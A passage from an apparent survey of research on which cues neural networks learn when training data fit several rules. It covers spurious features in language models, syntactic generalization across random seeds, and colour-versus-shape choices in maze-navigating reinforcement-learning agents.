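By the last block the probe predicts both cues equally well, so its final accuracy would not distinguish them. The hard cue has the longer code because the probe was still at chance on the early blocks.

Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo, an earlier language model, by training probes to predict either each word's part of speech in context or an arbitrary tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary. At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the parts of speech (93.7%). But the parts of speech had a shorter description length (173,000 bits) than the arbitrary tags (302,000 bits), so by that measure they were easier to predict. The ranking of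 two of the layers by accuracy also changed with the probe's random seed, while their ranking by description length stayed the same.

### Twenty pairs of cues

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They call the intended cue the target feature and the surface cue the spurious feature. The table shows a simplified version of one pair, in which the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular.

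| Sentence | Verb agrees with subject | Noun before verb is singular | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers of the boy sing | Yes | Yes | Grammatical |
| The teachers of the boys sings | No | No | Ungrammatical |
| The teachers of the boy sings | No | Yes | Ungrammatical |
| The teachers of the boys sing | Yes | No | Grammatical |

Each training set started with 2,000 sentences of the first two kinds, so the cues were fully confounded. The researchers then replaced a share r of the set (0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%) with sentences of the third kind, which have only the surface cue. A model that uses only this cue is right on 1 − r of the examples. Replacing 10% therefore gives the surface cue a predictivity of 0.9, while the intended cue is always right. The design tests how predictivity trades off against ease of use, as Hermann and colleagues did with artificial vectors, but here the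 researchers had to measure how easy each cue was to use because they couldn't set it directly.

Their measure is relative extractability, the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. They estimated the spurious feature's length by training the model to tell spurious-only sentences from sentences with neither feature, and the target feature's length by training it to tell spurious-only sentences from sentences with both. Unlike Voita and Titov, they let all the model's weights change. The measure therefore reflects how quickly the whole model learns each cue in isolation, and is closer to Wolnitza and Dellen's count of training epochs than to a probe on frozen activations.

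For BERT, subject–verb agreement in the more complex sentences took 181 bits, while the competing cue, the presence of particular words, took 12, giving a relative extractability of 12/181, or 0.07. When the competing cue was agreement with the nearest noun, subject–verb agreement took 173 bits and the competing cue took 319, a ratio of 1.8. The other target features concerned words such as "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation, and sentences such as "I know what he recognized", in which a question word takes the place of the object. Pairing the target features with surface cues such as sentence length and tense gave 20 datasets. The researchers ran each with three random seeds.

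When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models used the target even after training on fully confounded data. When the target was much harder to extract, they kept relying on the spurious feature until a large share of the examples contradicted it. The researchers ranked the pairs once by extractability and once by the model's F-score averaged over all the training mixtures. The F-score is a measure of accuracy that combines false alarms and misses. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings.

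| Model | Ratio of lengths | Difference of lengths | Length of target alone | Length of spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The first four models are pretrained transformers, and their correlations with the ratio and the difference are all statistically significant. The last is a simpler network in which only the word vectors are pretrained. It could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks, and most of those only when spurious-only sentences made up half of the data. Probe accuracy had no predictive power, because the models could learn nearly every feature in isolation.

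Lovering and colleagues conclude that relative extractability mostly explains behaviour better than the extractability of either feature alone, but for T5 the length of the target alone was the best predictor. The result for GPT-2 depends on how they measured the outcome. When they used the smallest share of spurious-only sentences at which a model reached an F-score of 0.99, the correlation with relative extractability was still strong for BERT (−0.79, with a negative correlation expected) but fell to −0.29 for GPT-2 and was no longer significant. The 20 pairs involve only three grammatical rules, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent pairs would.

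The test also left out sentences with only the target feature, the fourth kind in the table, because these are hard to construct for some of the rules. A model that answers "grammatical" only when both features are present (the red-and-circular rule from the introduction) would get a perfect score on the other three kinds. High scores therefore show that a model no longer treats the spurious feature as sufficient, but it may still be using that feature.

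This seems to have happened in an experiment with sequences of ten numbers, where the researchers could include target-only items. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to extract, a small network made no errors after training on data with only 0.1% spurious-only sequences. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making errors even when much of the data contradicted the spurious feature. For the harder targets, it learned to classify sequences with both features but not those with the target alone. The description lengths are crude here, though. The code for the matching rule took about 398,000 bits for 200,000 labels, twice as many as sending the labels without a probe would take, because the probe overfitted the small early blocks.

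The researchers acknowledge that they didn't show that extractability causes a model to use a cue. Being able to extract a cue after fine-tuning also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that some spurious features remain easy to extract even when the training data are balanced so that they don't predict the label. It proposes that these features work in combination with others, so representing them is still useful. For example, the effect of "not" on a review's meaning depends on the words around it.

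### Rewards instead of labels

Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce text that scores well on a reward signal. Here the cue determines which goal to pursue, so a model that learns the wrong cue can write fluent text of the wrong kind. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, applied the design of Lovering and colleagues to GPT-2 fine-tuned this way.

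GPT-2 continued film reviews from their opening words, usually preceded by a short prefix. A separate model scored how positive the result was. GPT-2 was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the training prefix was "A film review:" or "Movie review:". The target feature was the word "film", and the spurious feature was the initial "A". The researchers then tested the model on "Film review:" and "A movie review:", where the two features indicate opposite goals. A second group of tasks concerned toxic text.

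| Group | Target feature | Spurious feature | Length of spurious | Length of target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Even number of spaces | Initial hyphen | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| Sentiment | High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | "Film" | Initial "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment | Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
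| Sentiment | Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Sentiment | Initial hyphen | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |
| Toxicity | Even number of spaces | Initial hyphen | 245 | 829 | 0.29 |
| Toxicity | High rating out of ten | The word "prompt" | 96 | 216 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity | Initial space | Initial full stop | 282 | 137 | 2.06 |
| Toxicity | Initial hyphen | Even number of spaces | 851 | 249 | 3.42 |

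The extreme tasks set a hyphen against whether the number of spaces is odd or even, a feature the researchers chose because it is practically impossible for the model to extract. In both groups of tasks, after fully confounded training, the average reward on prompts with only one of the two features rose with the ratio. Cruz and colleagues describe the correlations as statistically significant, but they report fitted curves rather than coefficients, and the curves are based on six tasks in one group and four in the other. A larger version of GPT-2 gave similar results, although the researchers used the smaller model's description lengths to predict them.

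Adding spurious-only prompts also had roughly the expected effect. The models needed 1% of the prompts to be spurious-only before they earned a high reward on such prompts in the "film" task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in the space-counting task, the same order as the ratios. In the tasks with the easiest targets, they earned a high reward without any being added.

At the 50% share, negative text earned the reward on three quarters of the training prompts, and the model learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Its reward was high on spurious-only prompts but fell sharply on prompts with both features. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show that the model learned to count spaces.

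Prompts with only the target feature gave mixed results, which supports the concern about Lovering and colleagues' test. More separating examples raised the reward on these prompts in the rating task, but not in most of the others. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of training prompt, rather than learning that only the target feature mattered. They also left out runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, since those runs had not converged on a good policy, so the results give little information about how often training fails.

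### How much text before the preference changes

Neither of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining, but Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained three versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on each of four amounts of text (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words) and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion.

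Each of the 20 fully confounded tasks paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the". Sentences labelled 0 had neither feature, but they did have an "-ing" verb in a subordinate clause, so a model using the linguistic feature had to find the main verb. The test sentences came from different templates, and each had one feature without the other. The score was the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels, from −1 for a model that always followed the surface feature to 1 for one that always followed the linguistic feature.

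The researchers first fine-tuned every model on each feature alone. Nearly all the models learned the features and applied them to new templates, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two of the linguistic features poorly. The researchers left out the combinations of model and feature that failed, so an inability to learn one of the features can't explain the remaining preferences.

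They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous examples with ones that supported the linguistic feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of separating examples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partly switched at 0% |

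When both features predicted the training labels equally well, only RoBERTa-base preferred linguistic features with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature. The models relied on title case more persistently than on any other surface cue, while sentence length had little influence even on models with less pretraining. When the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 examples in 10,000 where the two features disagreed to favor the linguistic one. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed about 100.

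Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic features long before it learns to prefer them. Their controls support this, but they measured only whether a model could learn a feature, not how quickly. Additional pretraining may have made the linguistic features easier to extract even after the models could learn them, which would fit the account of Lovering and colleagues. The amount of text a model needs before it prefers linguistic features is also uncertain, because Warstadt and colleagues tested no models pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. RoBERTa-base also learned from news and web pages, while the other versions saw only encyclopedia articles and books, so the type of text may explain part of the difference.

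### Sixteen examples in a prompt

A large language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This in-context learning leaves many tasks ambiguous because a prompt holds so few examples. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. For instance, all the texts labelled 1 might be positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews. They then asked the models to label texts on which the two rules disagreed, such as a positive restaurant review. They tested each pair of rules on 1,200 of these texts, with three different sets of examples.

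Both versions, davinci and text-davinci-002, strongly preferred sentiment to other features of a review, such as its source, length or final punctuation mark. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Davinci tended to rely on surface cues such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002, which had additional training to follow instructions, relied on meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have included similar tasks. Neither model had a clear preference on comments labelled for toxicity.

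The researchers then tried to make the models follow the surface feature. The table shows the share of conflict items each model classified by that feature, averaged over all tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Davinci | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1 | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction that describes the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
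| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that separate the two rules | 65.5% | 51.6% |

On average, meaningful labels worked slightly better for text-davinci-002 than examples that ruled out the other cue, and an instruction helped only the model that had learned to follow instructions. However, text-davinci-002 continued to classify reviews by sentiment even when the prompt included instructions to use punctuation or examples that ruled out sentiment.

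All the language models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and most are tiny by current standards. Warstadt and colleagues' results suggest that preferences can change with more pretraining, so the cues that won in these models may not win in newer ones. Testing whether relative extractability still predicts which cue wins would require measuring description lengths in current models.

More recent work mainly tries to fix the ambiguity. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on AmbiMath, a set of examples that fit more than one rule. Its method adds a description of the task in ordinary language as an extra training signal, which favours the intended rule while the model learns the details from the examples. This resembles the instructions in Si and colleagues' prompts, except that it changes the model's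 weights. The method requires developers to know which rule they want and to notice that the examples also fit another, which they may miss when the competing cue is as inconspicuous as an initial "A".

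## Word order or syntax: same training, different seeds

English questions create a more natural conflict than surface cues such as title case or an initial "A", which have little to do with grammar. The conflict is between word order and sentence structure, and networks with identical training data often resolve it differently. To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. This result could come from either move-first, which takes the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move-main, which takes the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "My walrus that will eat can giggle".

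| Step | Move-first | Move-main |
|---|---|---|
| Find the auxiliary | Reading from the left, the first is "will" | Without "that will eat", which describes the walrus, the sentence is "My walrus can giggle", so it is "can" |
| Move it to the front | Will my walrus that eat can giggle? | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? |

English speakers use move-main. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that rule out move-first, and so must be born with a constraint that favours rules based on sentence structure. Other linguists doubt that these questions are so rare. Standard networks have no built-in constraint of this kind, so researchers can test which rule they learn from data that fit both.

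### Recurrent networks and question formation

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal summary after each word, on an artificial fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence told the network either to copy it or to turn it into a question. None of the training questions had a relative clause in the subject, so the word-order rule and the syntactic rule always gave the same, correct answer. The networks saw sentences with such subjects only in the copying examples.

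The researchers compared three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates the summary. These were the simple recurrent network (SRN) and the GRU and LSTM, which have gates that control what they retain. They tested each unit with and without attention, which lets a network use summaries from earlier points in the input while producing its output. With two versions of the language and 100 random seeds per combination, they trained 1,200 networks. Five of the six architectures got over 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly right. The exception, the SRN without attention, often confused words of the same type.

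On the held-out questions, even the best architecture got only about 13% of the sentences exactly right. The researchers therefore scored the first word, which shows whether the network chose "can" or "will" in the walrus example. The GRU with attention was the only architecture that strongly preferred the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, as did most LSTMs. Most LSTMs with attention scored low, but one chose the main auxiliary almost every time.

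All six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often in the version of the language where auxiliaries agreed with their subjects. Agreement is another clue to structure, because a verb must match its own subject even when another noun is closer.

The first-word score overstates how often the networks followed move-main. The GRUs with attention put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted it from its old position in only 3% of their questions, while they carried out move-first in full in 7%. In 24%, they put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, which would give "Can my walrus that eat can giggle?" Children learning English often repeat an auxiliary, but a study of their errors found none of this kind. A network with a high score therefore prefers the main auxiliary but may not have learned the whole rule.

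A linear probe could identify the main auxiliary from the sentence summaries of GRUs and LSTMs, including those that nearly always moved the first auxiliary. Those networks followed word order although their summaries contained the information that move-main requires.

### Small changes to the architecture

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained over 3,500 more networks. They tested location-based attention, which chooses positions without using the representations of the words there, and content-based attention, which does use them. The table gives the median share of held-out questions that began with the main auxiliary, across 100 seeds.

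| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The networks with attention in the 2018 study used location-based attention, so both studies found that the GRU with location-based attention preferred move-main. Content-based attention pushed the GRU away from move-main but pushed the SRN towards it.

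Seeds varied widely around the median. SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, so some mostly followed word order and others mostly chose the main auxiliary. The learning rate and network size also seemed to affect the choice.

McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM to how they store numbers. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1, while one of the LSTM's two memory vectors can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and track their positions. With location-based attention, adding a limit to the LSTM raised its score from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54.

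A preference for the main auxiliary could still be specific to questions. To test this, the researchers trained the networks to change verbs from past to present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "swim". The training sentences were again consistent with both rules. Every recurrent architecture that had learned the task used the nearest noun on the held-out sentences, with median scores for the correct verb between 0.00 and 0.05.

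Only one model learned the structural rule in both tasks, scoring 0.99 on questions and 0.94 on tense. It combined the words of each sentence according to the correct parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure. It needed the correct trees, since its scores dropped to 0.05 and 0.07 when the researchers gave it trees that ignored the grammar. The architecture did not force it to learn the structural rule, because it learned either rule when the training data clearly supported that rule.

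### One hundred copies of BERT

The networks above learned from scratch on artificial sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen looked for similar variation in a pretrained model on natural text. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

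The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to reveal when a model relies on shallow rules. One is the word-overlap rule, under which a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule led to BERT's error about the lawyer and the judge.

| Test items | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
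| Overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Overlap misleads, all five kinds | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the tourist by the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Even the best run followed the overlap on nearly half of the misleading pairs in HANS, where random guessing would score 50%. Every run accepted at least 93% of the pairs that overlap classified correctly, so the better runs did not simply answer "no" more often on all pairs.

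The published averages also suggest that the runs differed in something more general than their answers to particular items, which the scores for Inception's shape bias could not show. The misleading items come in five equally weighted kinds, and the standard deviations across runs were 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 percentage points. The standard deviation of the overall score would be about 6 points if a run's scores on the five kinds were unrelated, and 13 if they all rose and fell together. The reported figure is 12, so a run that handled swapped subjects well usually handled the other constructions well too.

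A later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that runs that made some use of syntax and runs that relied on overlap lay in separate basins of the loss surface.

Unlike the walrus training questions, MNLI is not fully confounded. It includes the exceptions to the overlap rule that Lovering and colleagues counted, so overlap is not a perfect cue there. A run that relied entirely on overlap would get those pairs wrong, and the runs seem to have differed in how much they learned from them. The pretrained weights probably matter too, since RoBERTa came to prefer linguistic features only after a great deal of pretraining. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating BERT's pretraining with new seeds would make the results vary even more.

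### Training data that make the outcome stable

Researchers later repeated the question task with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied how the copying examples affect which rule the network learns. These examples don't ask for a question, so they don't directly favour either rule. The paper sorts them into two types. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the verb directly follows its subject.

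They trained six-layer transformers with 50 seeds for each mixture and measured accuracy on the held-out questions, where move-main scores 100% and move-first 0%.

| Copying examples | Result on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| All right-branching | About 25%, close to random guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0% |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | Runs that settled split between 0% and 100% |
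| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for move-main |

Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to what a model needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is next to its verb, so word order is enough. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to retain the subject across a clause of varying length, and representing the structure becomes more efficient. Similarly, in the 2018 experiment, evidence of structure from agreement influenced which rule a model learned for questions.

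The seed mattered most when the two types competed. On the original data, every run scored 0% on the held-out questions once its training loss had levelled off, which means that it had learned move-first. Accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung up and down by large amounts, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. The researchers measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints, which they saved every 2,000 steps:

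instability = average of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous checkpoint|

A run that stays at 100% scores zero, and one that changes by 40 percentage points each time scores 0.4. In these mixtures, the stable runs all finished at 0% or 100%, so none had settled on a blend of the rules. An unstable run's final percentage depends on when training stops, as Inception's shape bias did, so it is weak evidence of which rule a network tends to learn from that seed.

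The variety of the copying examples also mattered. Qin and colleagues used only centre-embedded examples and changed the number of distinct parse trees among them. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models memorised the structures they had seen and applied move-main only to similar sentences. With 5 to 20, the runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on move-main. However, when 99% of the copying examples were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1% led the models to settle reliably on move-first instead.

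Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, report more mixed results with 80 seeds per setting. Some runs used move-first even when all the copying sentences favoured move-main, perhaps because those sentences weren't varied enough. They also compared network sizes, with 90% of the copying sentences favouring move-main. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100% but some scored 0%, so the larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but different seeds could still lead to opposite rules.

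### Reading the rule before the conflict appears

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, also found two clusters among 79 transformers trained on questions. They then looked for signs of a model's rule in its attention on ordinary sentences, where both rules give the same answer. Models whose attention reflected sentence structure were more likely to use move-main on the held-out questions.

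They studied this more closely with 270 transformers that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules worked on the training data: checking that the brackets were properly nested, or checking only that there were as many opening as closing ones. The rules disagree on "))((", which has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either, depending on the seed and training settings.

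Attention patterns that tracked nesting predicted which models would use the nesting rule, but some of the components that produced those patterns worked against the rule. Disabling the corresponding components in the question models left their answers unchanged. A pattern can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without causing it, so the prediction doesn't explain why one seed led to syntax and another to word order.

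### Stacks and larger models

Besides training on other kinds of data, changing a network's design can make it favour syntax. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Programs that parse sentences use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. Transformers with a stack that could represent several possible parses at once did best across the tasks. In one case, the networks produced 32% of the held-out questions exactly, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work on models without parse trees. This is a clear shift towards move-main, although they still got most of the questions wrong.

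Evidence from larger models is more indirect. Zhao and colleagues took two sizes of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, replaced some of the last weights with random ones, and continued training on mixtures of news articles and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When 10% of the data were questions, the models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one that learned to answer in the required format and one that scored near zero. All the models with 1.5 billion weights learned the format from that mixture, but they split the same way when there were fewer questions. The experiment tests whether a model learns a skill, rather than which of two working cues it uses.

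*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models with 3 billion weights that trained on artificial data before ordinary text. Across three seeds, this extra training raised average performance on other tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so in a single run it could have appeared to help or harm grammar. These differences are much smaller than those between the BERT runs, but the test doesn't deliberately set word order against syntax, so it can't show whether larger models trained from different seeds still differ in which one they follow.

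## Maze agents choosing between a yellow gem and a red line

Agents that learn from reward can face the same ambiguity as the networks that learned to form questions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent usually went to the gem, which matched the old goal in colour, rather than the red line, which matched it in shape.

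The mazes came from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. An agent trained in only a few mazes could memorise the routes, so the researchers used 100,000. They put the line in a random place in each, so its location couldn't serve as a cue. In the paper's best-known experiment, by contrast, the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to run there rather than to the coin. The maze agent was a convolutional network that chose its moves from an image of the screen. It trained for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes a move more likely when it leads to more reward than the network predicted, and limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour.

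The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding episodes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for colour over shape. They count it as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, because the training reward is equally consistent with a goal of collecting yellow objects.

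### A line that often disappeared

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reproduce the result with the original code and found a flaw in the images. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, so in the largest ones a square is only two or three pixels wide in the shrunken image. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Objects that were still visible consisted of one to four coloured pixels. The line's yellow also differed slightly from the gem's, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

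Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original evidence relatively weak because the agent often couldn't see the red line at all. As a rough estimate, suppose an agent with no preference walks to whichever object it can see, and is equally likely to reach either one when it can see both or neither. It would collect the gem on 50% of levels plus half the difference in visibility (80% for the gem, 50% for the line), or 65%. An agent that took the gem whenever it could see it would score between 80% and 90%, depending on how often both objects were invisible at once. The reported 89% is too high for an indifferent agent, so visibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the experiment is still a poor test of shape, because an object of one to four pixels has hardly any shape.

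The flaw also affected training. If the yellow line was invisible in half of the training mazes, the agent may have learned a search strategy, such as following the left wall, as well as how to recognise the line.

### A smaller maze

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colours, in which the red, green and blue values of each pixel are either 0 or 255. They made every maze 5 × 5 squares, so that both shapes appeared large enough on the screen for the agent to receive them intact. They also changed the generator so that mazes had no dead ends and the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line preferred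 the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

They measured an agent's preference as the share of test levels on which it reached a given object before the other. Even an agent that wants only one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To find out how often, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore count a score of 80% as a full preference. If an agent heads for object A on a share q of the levels, its score for A is

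0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

so a score of 50% means no preference, and a score of 65% means that the agent headed for A on three quarters of the levels.

They measure capability by the average number of steps an agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps, and one that moves at random takes about 96. Combined with their other measure, this distinguishes an agent that has adopted a different goal from one that has stopped working. The average can mislead if an agent gets stuck on some levels. An agent that solved 60% of the levels in 4 steps and got stuck on the rest until the 500-step limit would average 202 steps, worse than random movement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that this rarely happened.

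Every agent faced the same 1,000 unseen levels in each test, so the standard error of a preference score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Differences between agents are therefore much more reliable than differences between the Inception networks, whose shape bias was measured on 30 or 50 items.

### One hundred seeds

The researchers first trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. The same agents then chose between the yellow gem and a line of another colour.

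When the line was red, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem and could still navigate. Several navigated just as well but had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate properly.

A simple preference for colour over shape doesn't explain why the red and green lines gave different results, since both have the right shape and the wrong colour. The random seed also mattered more than the original experiment suggested. Two agents with the same architecture, training procedure and skill could make opposite choices between the gem and the green line.

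### Yellow as red plus green

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green grids.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

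An agent could therefore find the yellow line by looking for bright spots in the red channel, the green channel, or both. On a textured background it could also use the blue channel, where the line shows up as a dark mark. These methods all work equally well in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent settles on one or more channels more or less arbitrarily, and that its apparent preference for colour or shape follows from that choice.

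The simplest version of this account makes definite predictions. Suppose the background is black, and an agent ignores shape and goes to whichever object is brighter in the channels it uses.

| Channels the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | Tie | Gem | Red line |
| Green only | Gem | Tie | Green line |
| Both equally | Gem | Gem | Tie |

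An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect the red line, so it goes to the gem. An observer would conclude that it chooses by colour, although it would also go to a green, white or cyan object. The agents with no preference fit this account too, if they relied on the red channel, where the line and the gem are equally bright.

According to the table, no agent should choose a line over the gem, yet many agents chose the green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by proposing that these agents had learned to detect the goal mainly through the green channel. But the green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in that channel and differ only in form. An agent that clearly preferred the line must also have responded to its form, or else avoided the gem because of its red signal. So even under this explanation, the channel determines which objects an agent can see, and something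 else must determine which of those it chooses.

### Black backgrounds

The account doesn't by itself explain why the red and green lines gave different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to Procgen's background textures, whose colours aren't spread evenly over the three channels. A goal may stand out better in one channel than in another, which would lead more agents to use that channel. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on pure black backgrounds and gave each 14 tests. The red and green lines then gave much more similar results against the gem. With grey backgrounds, the difference between red and green also disappeared, but many more agents lost some of their ability to navigate.

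On a black background, the red and green channels are in nearly the same position as the two cues in the toy network from the introduction. If a filter in the network's first layer has the weight w_R on red and w_G on green, its response to a yellow pixel is

255w_R + 255w_G

The red and green channels have the same values wherever the yellow line appears, so the difference between their weights again depends on their starting values. That difference has no effect until the agent sees a red line, which produces a response of 255w_R, or a green line, which produces 255w_G.

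The choice between a red line and a green line measures this difference most directly, because the two have the same shape. The 100 agents split roughly evenly between the two. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some of their ability to navigate, while those that preferred the green line didn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that this asymmetry comes from the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

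### How much the channels explain

If agents choose the gem over the red line because they rely on the green channel, the agents that most prefer the green line to the red one should also most prefer the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than they had expected.

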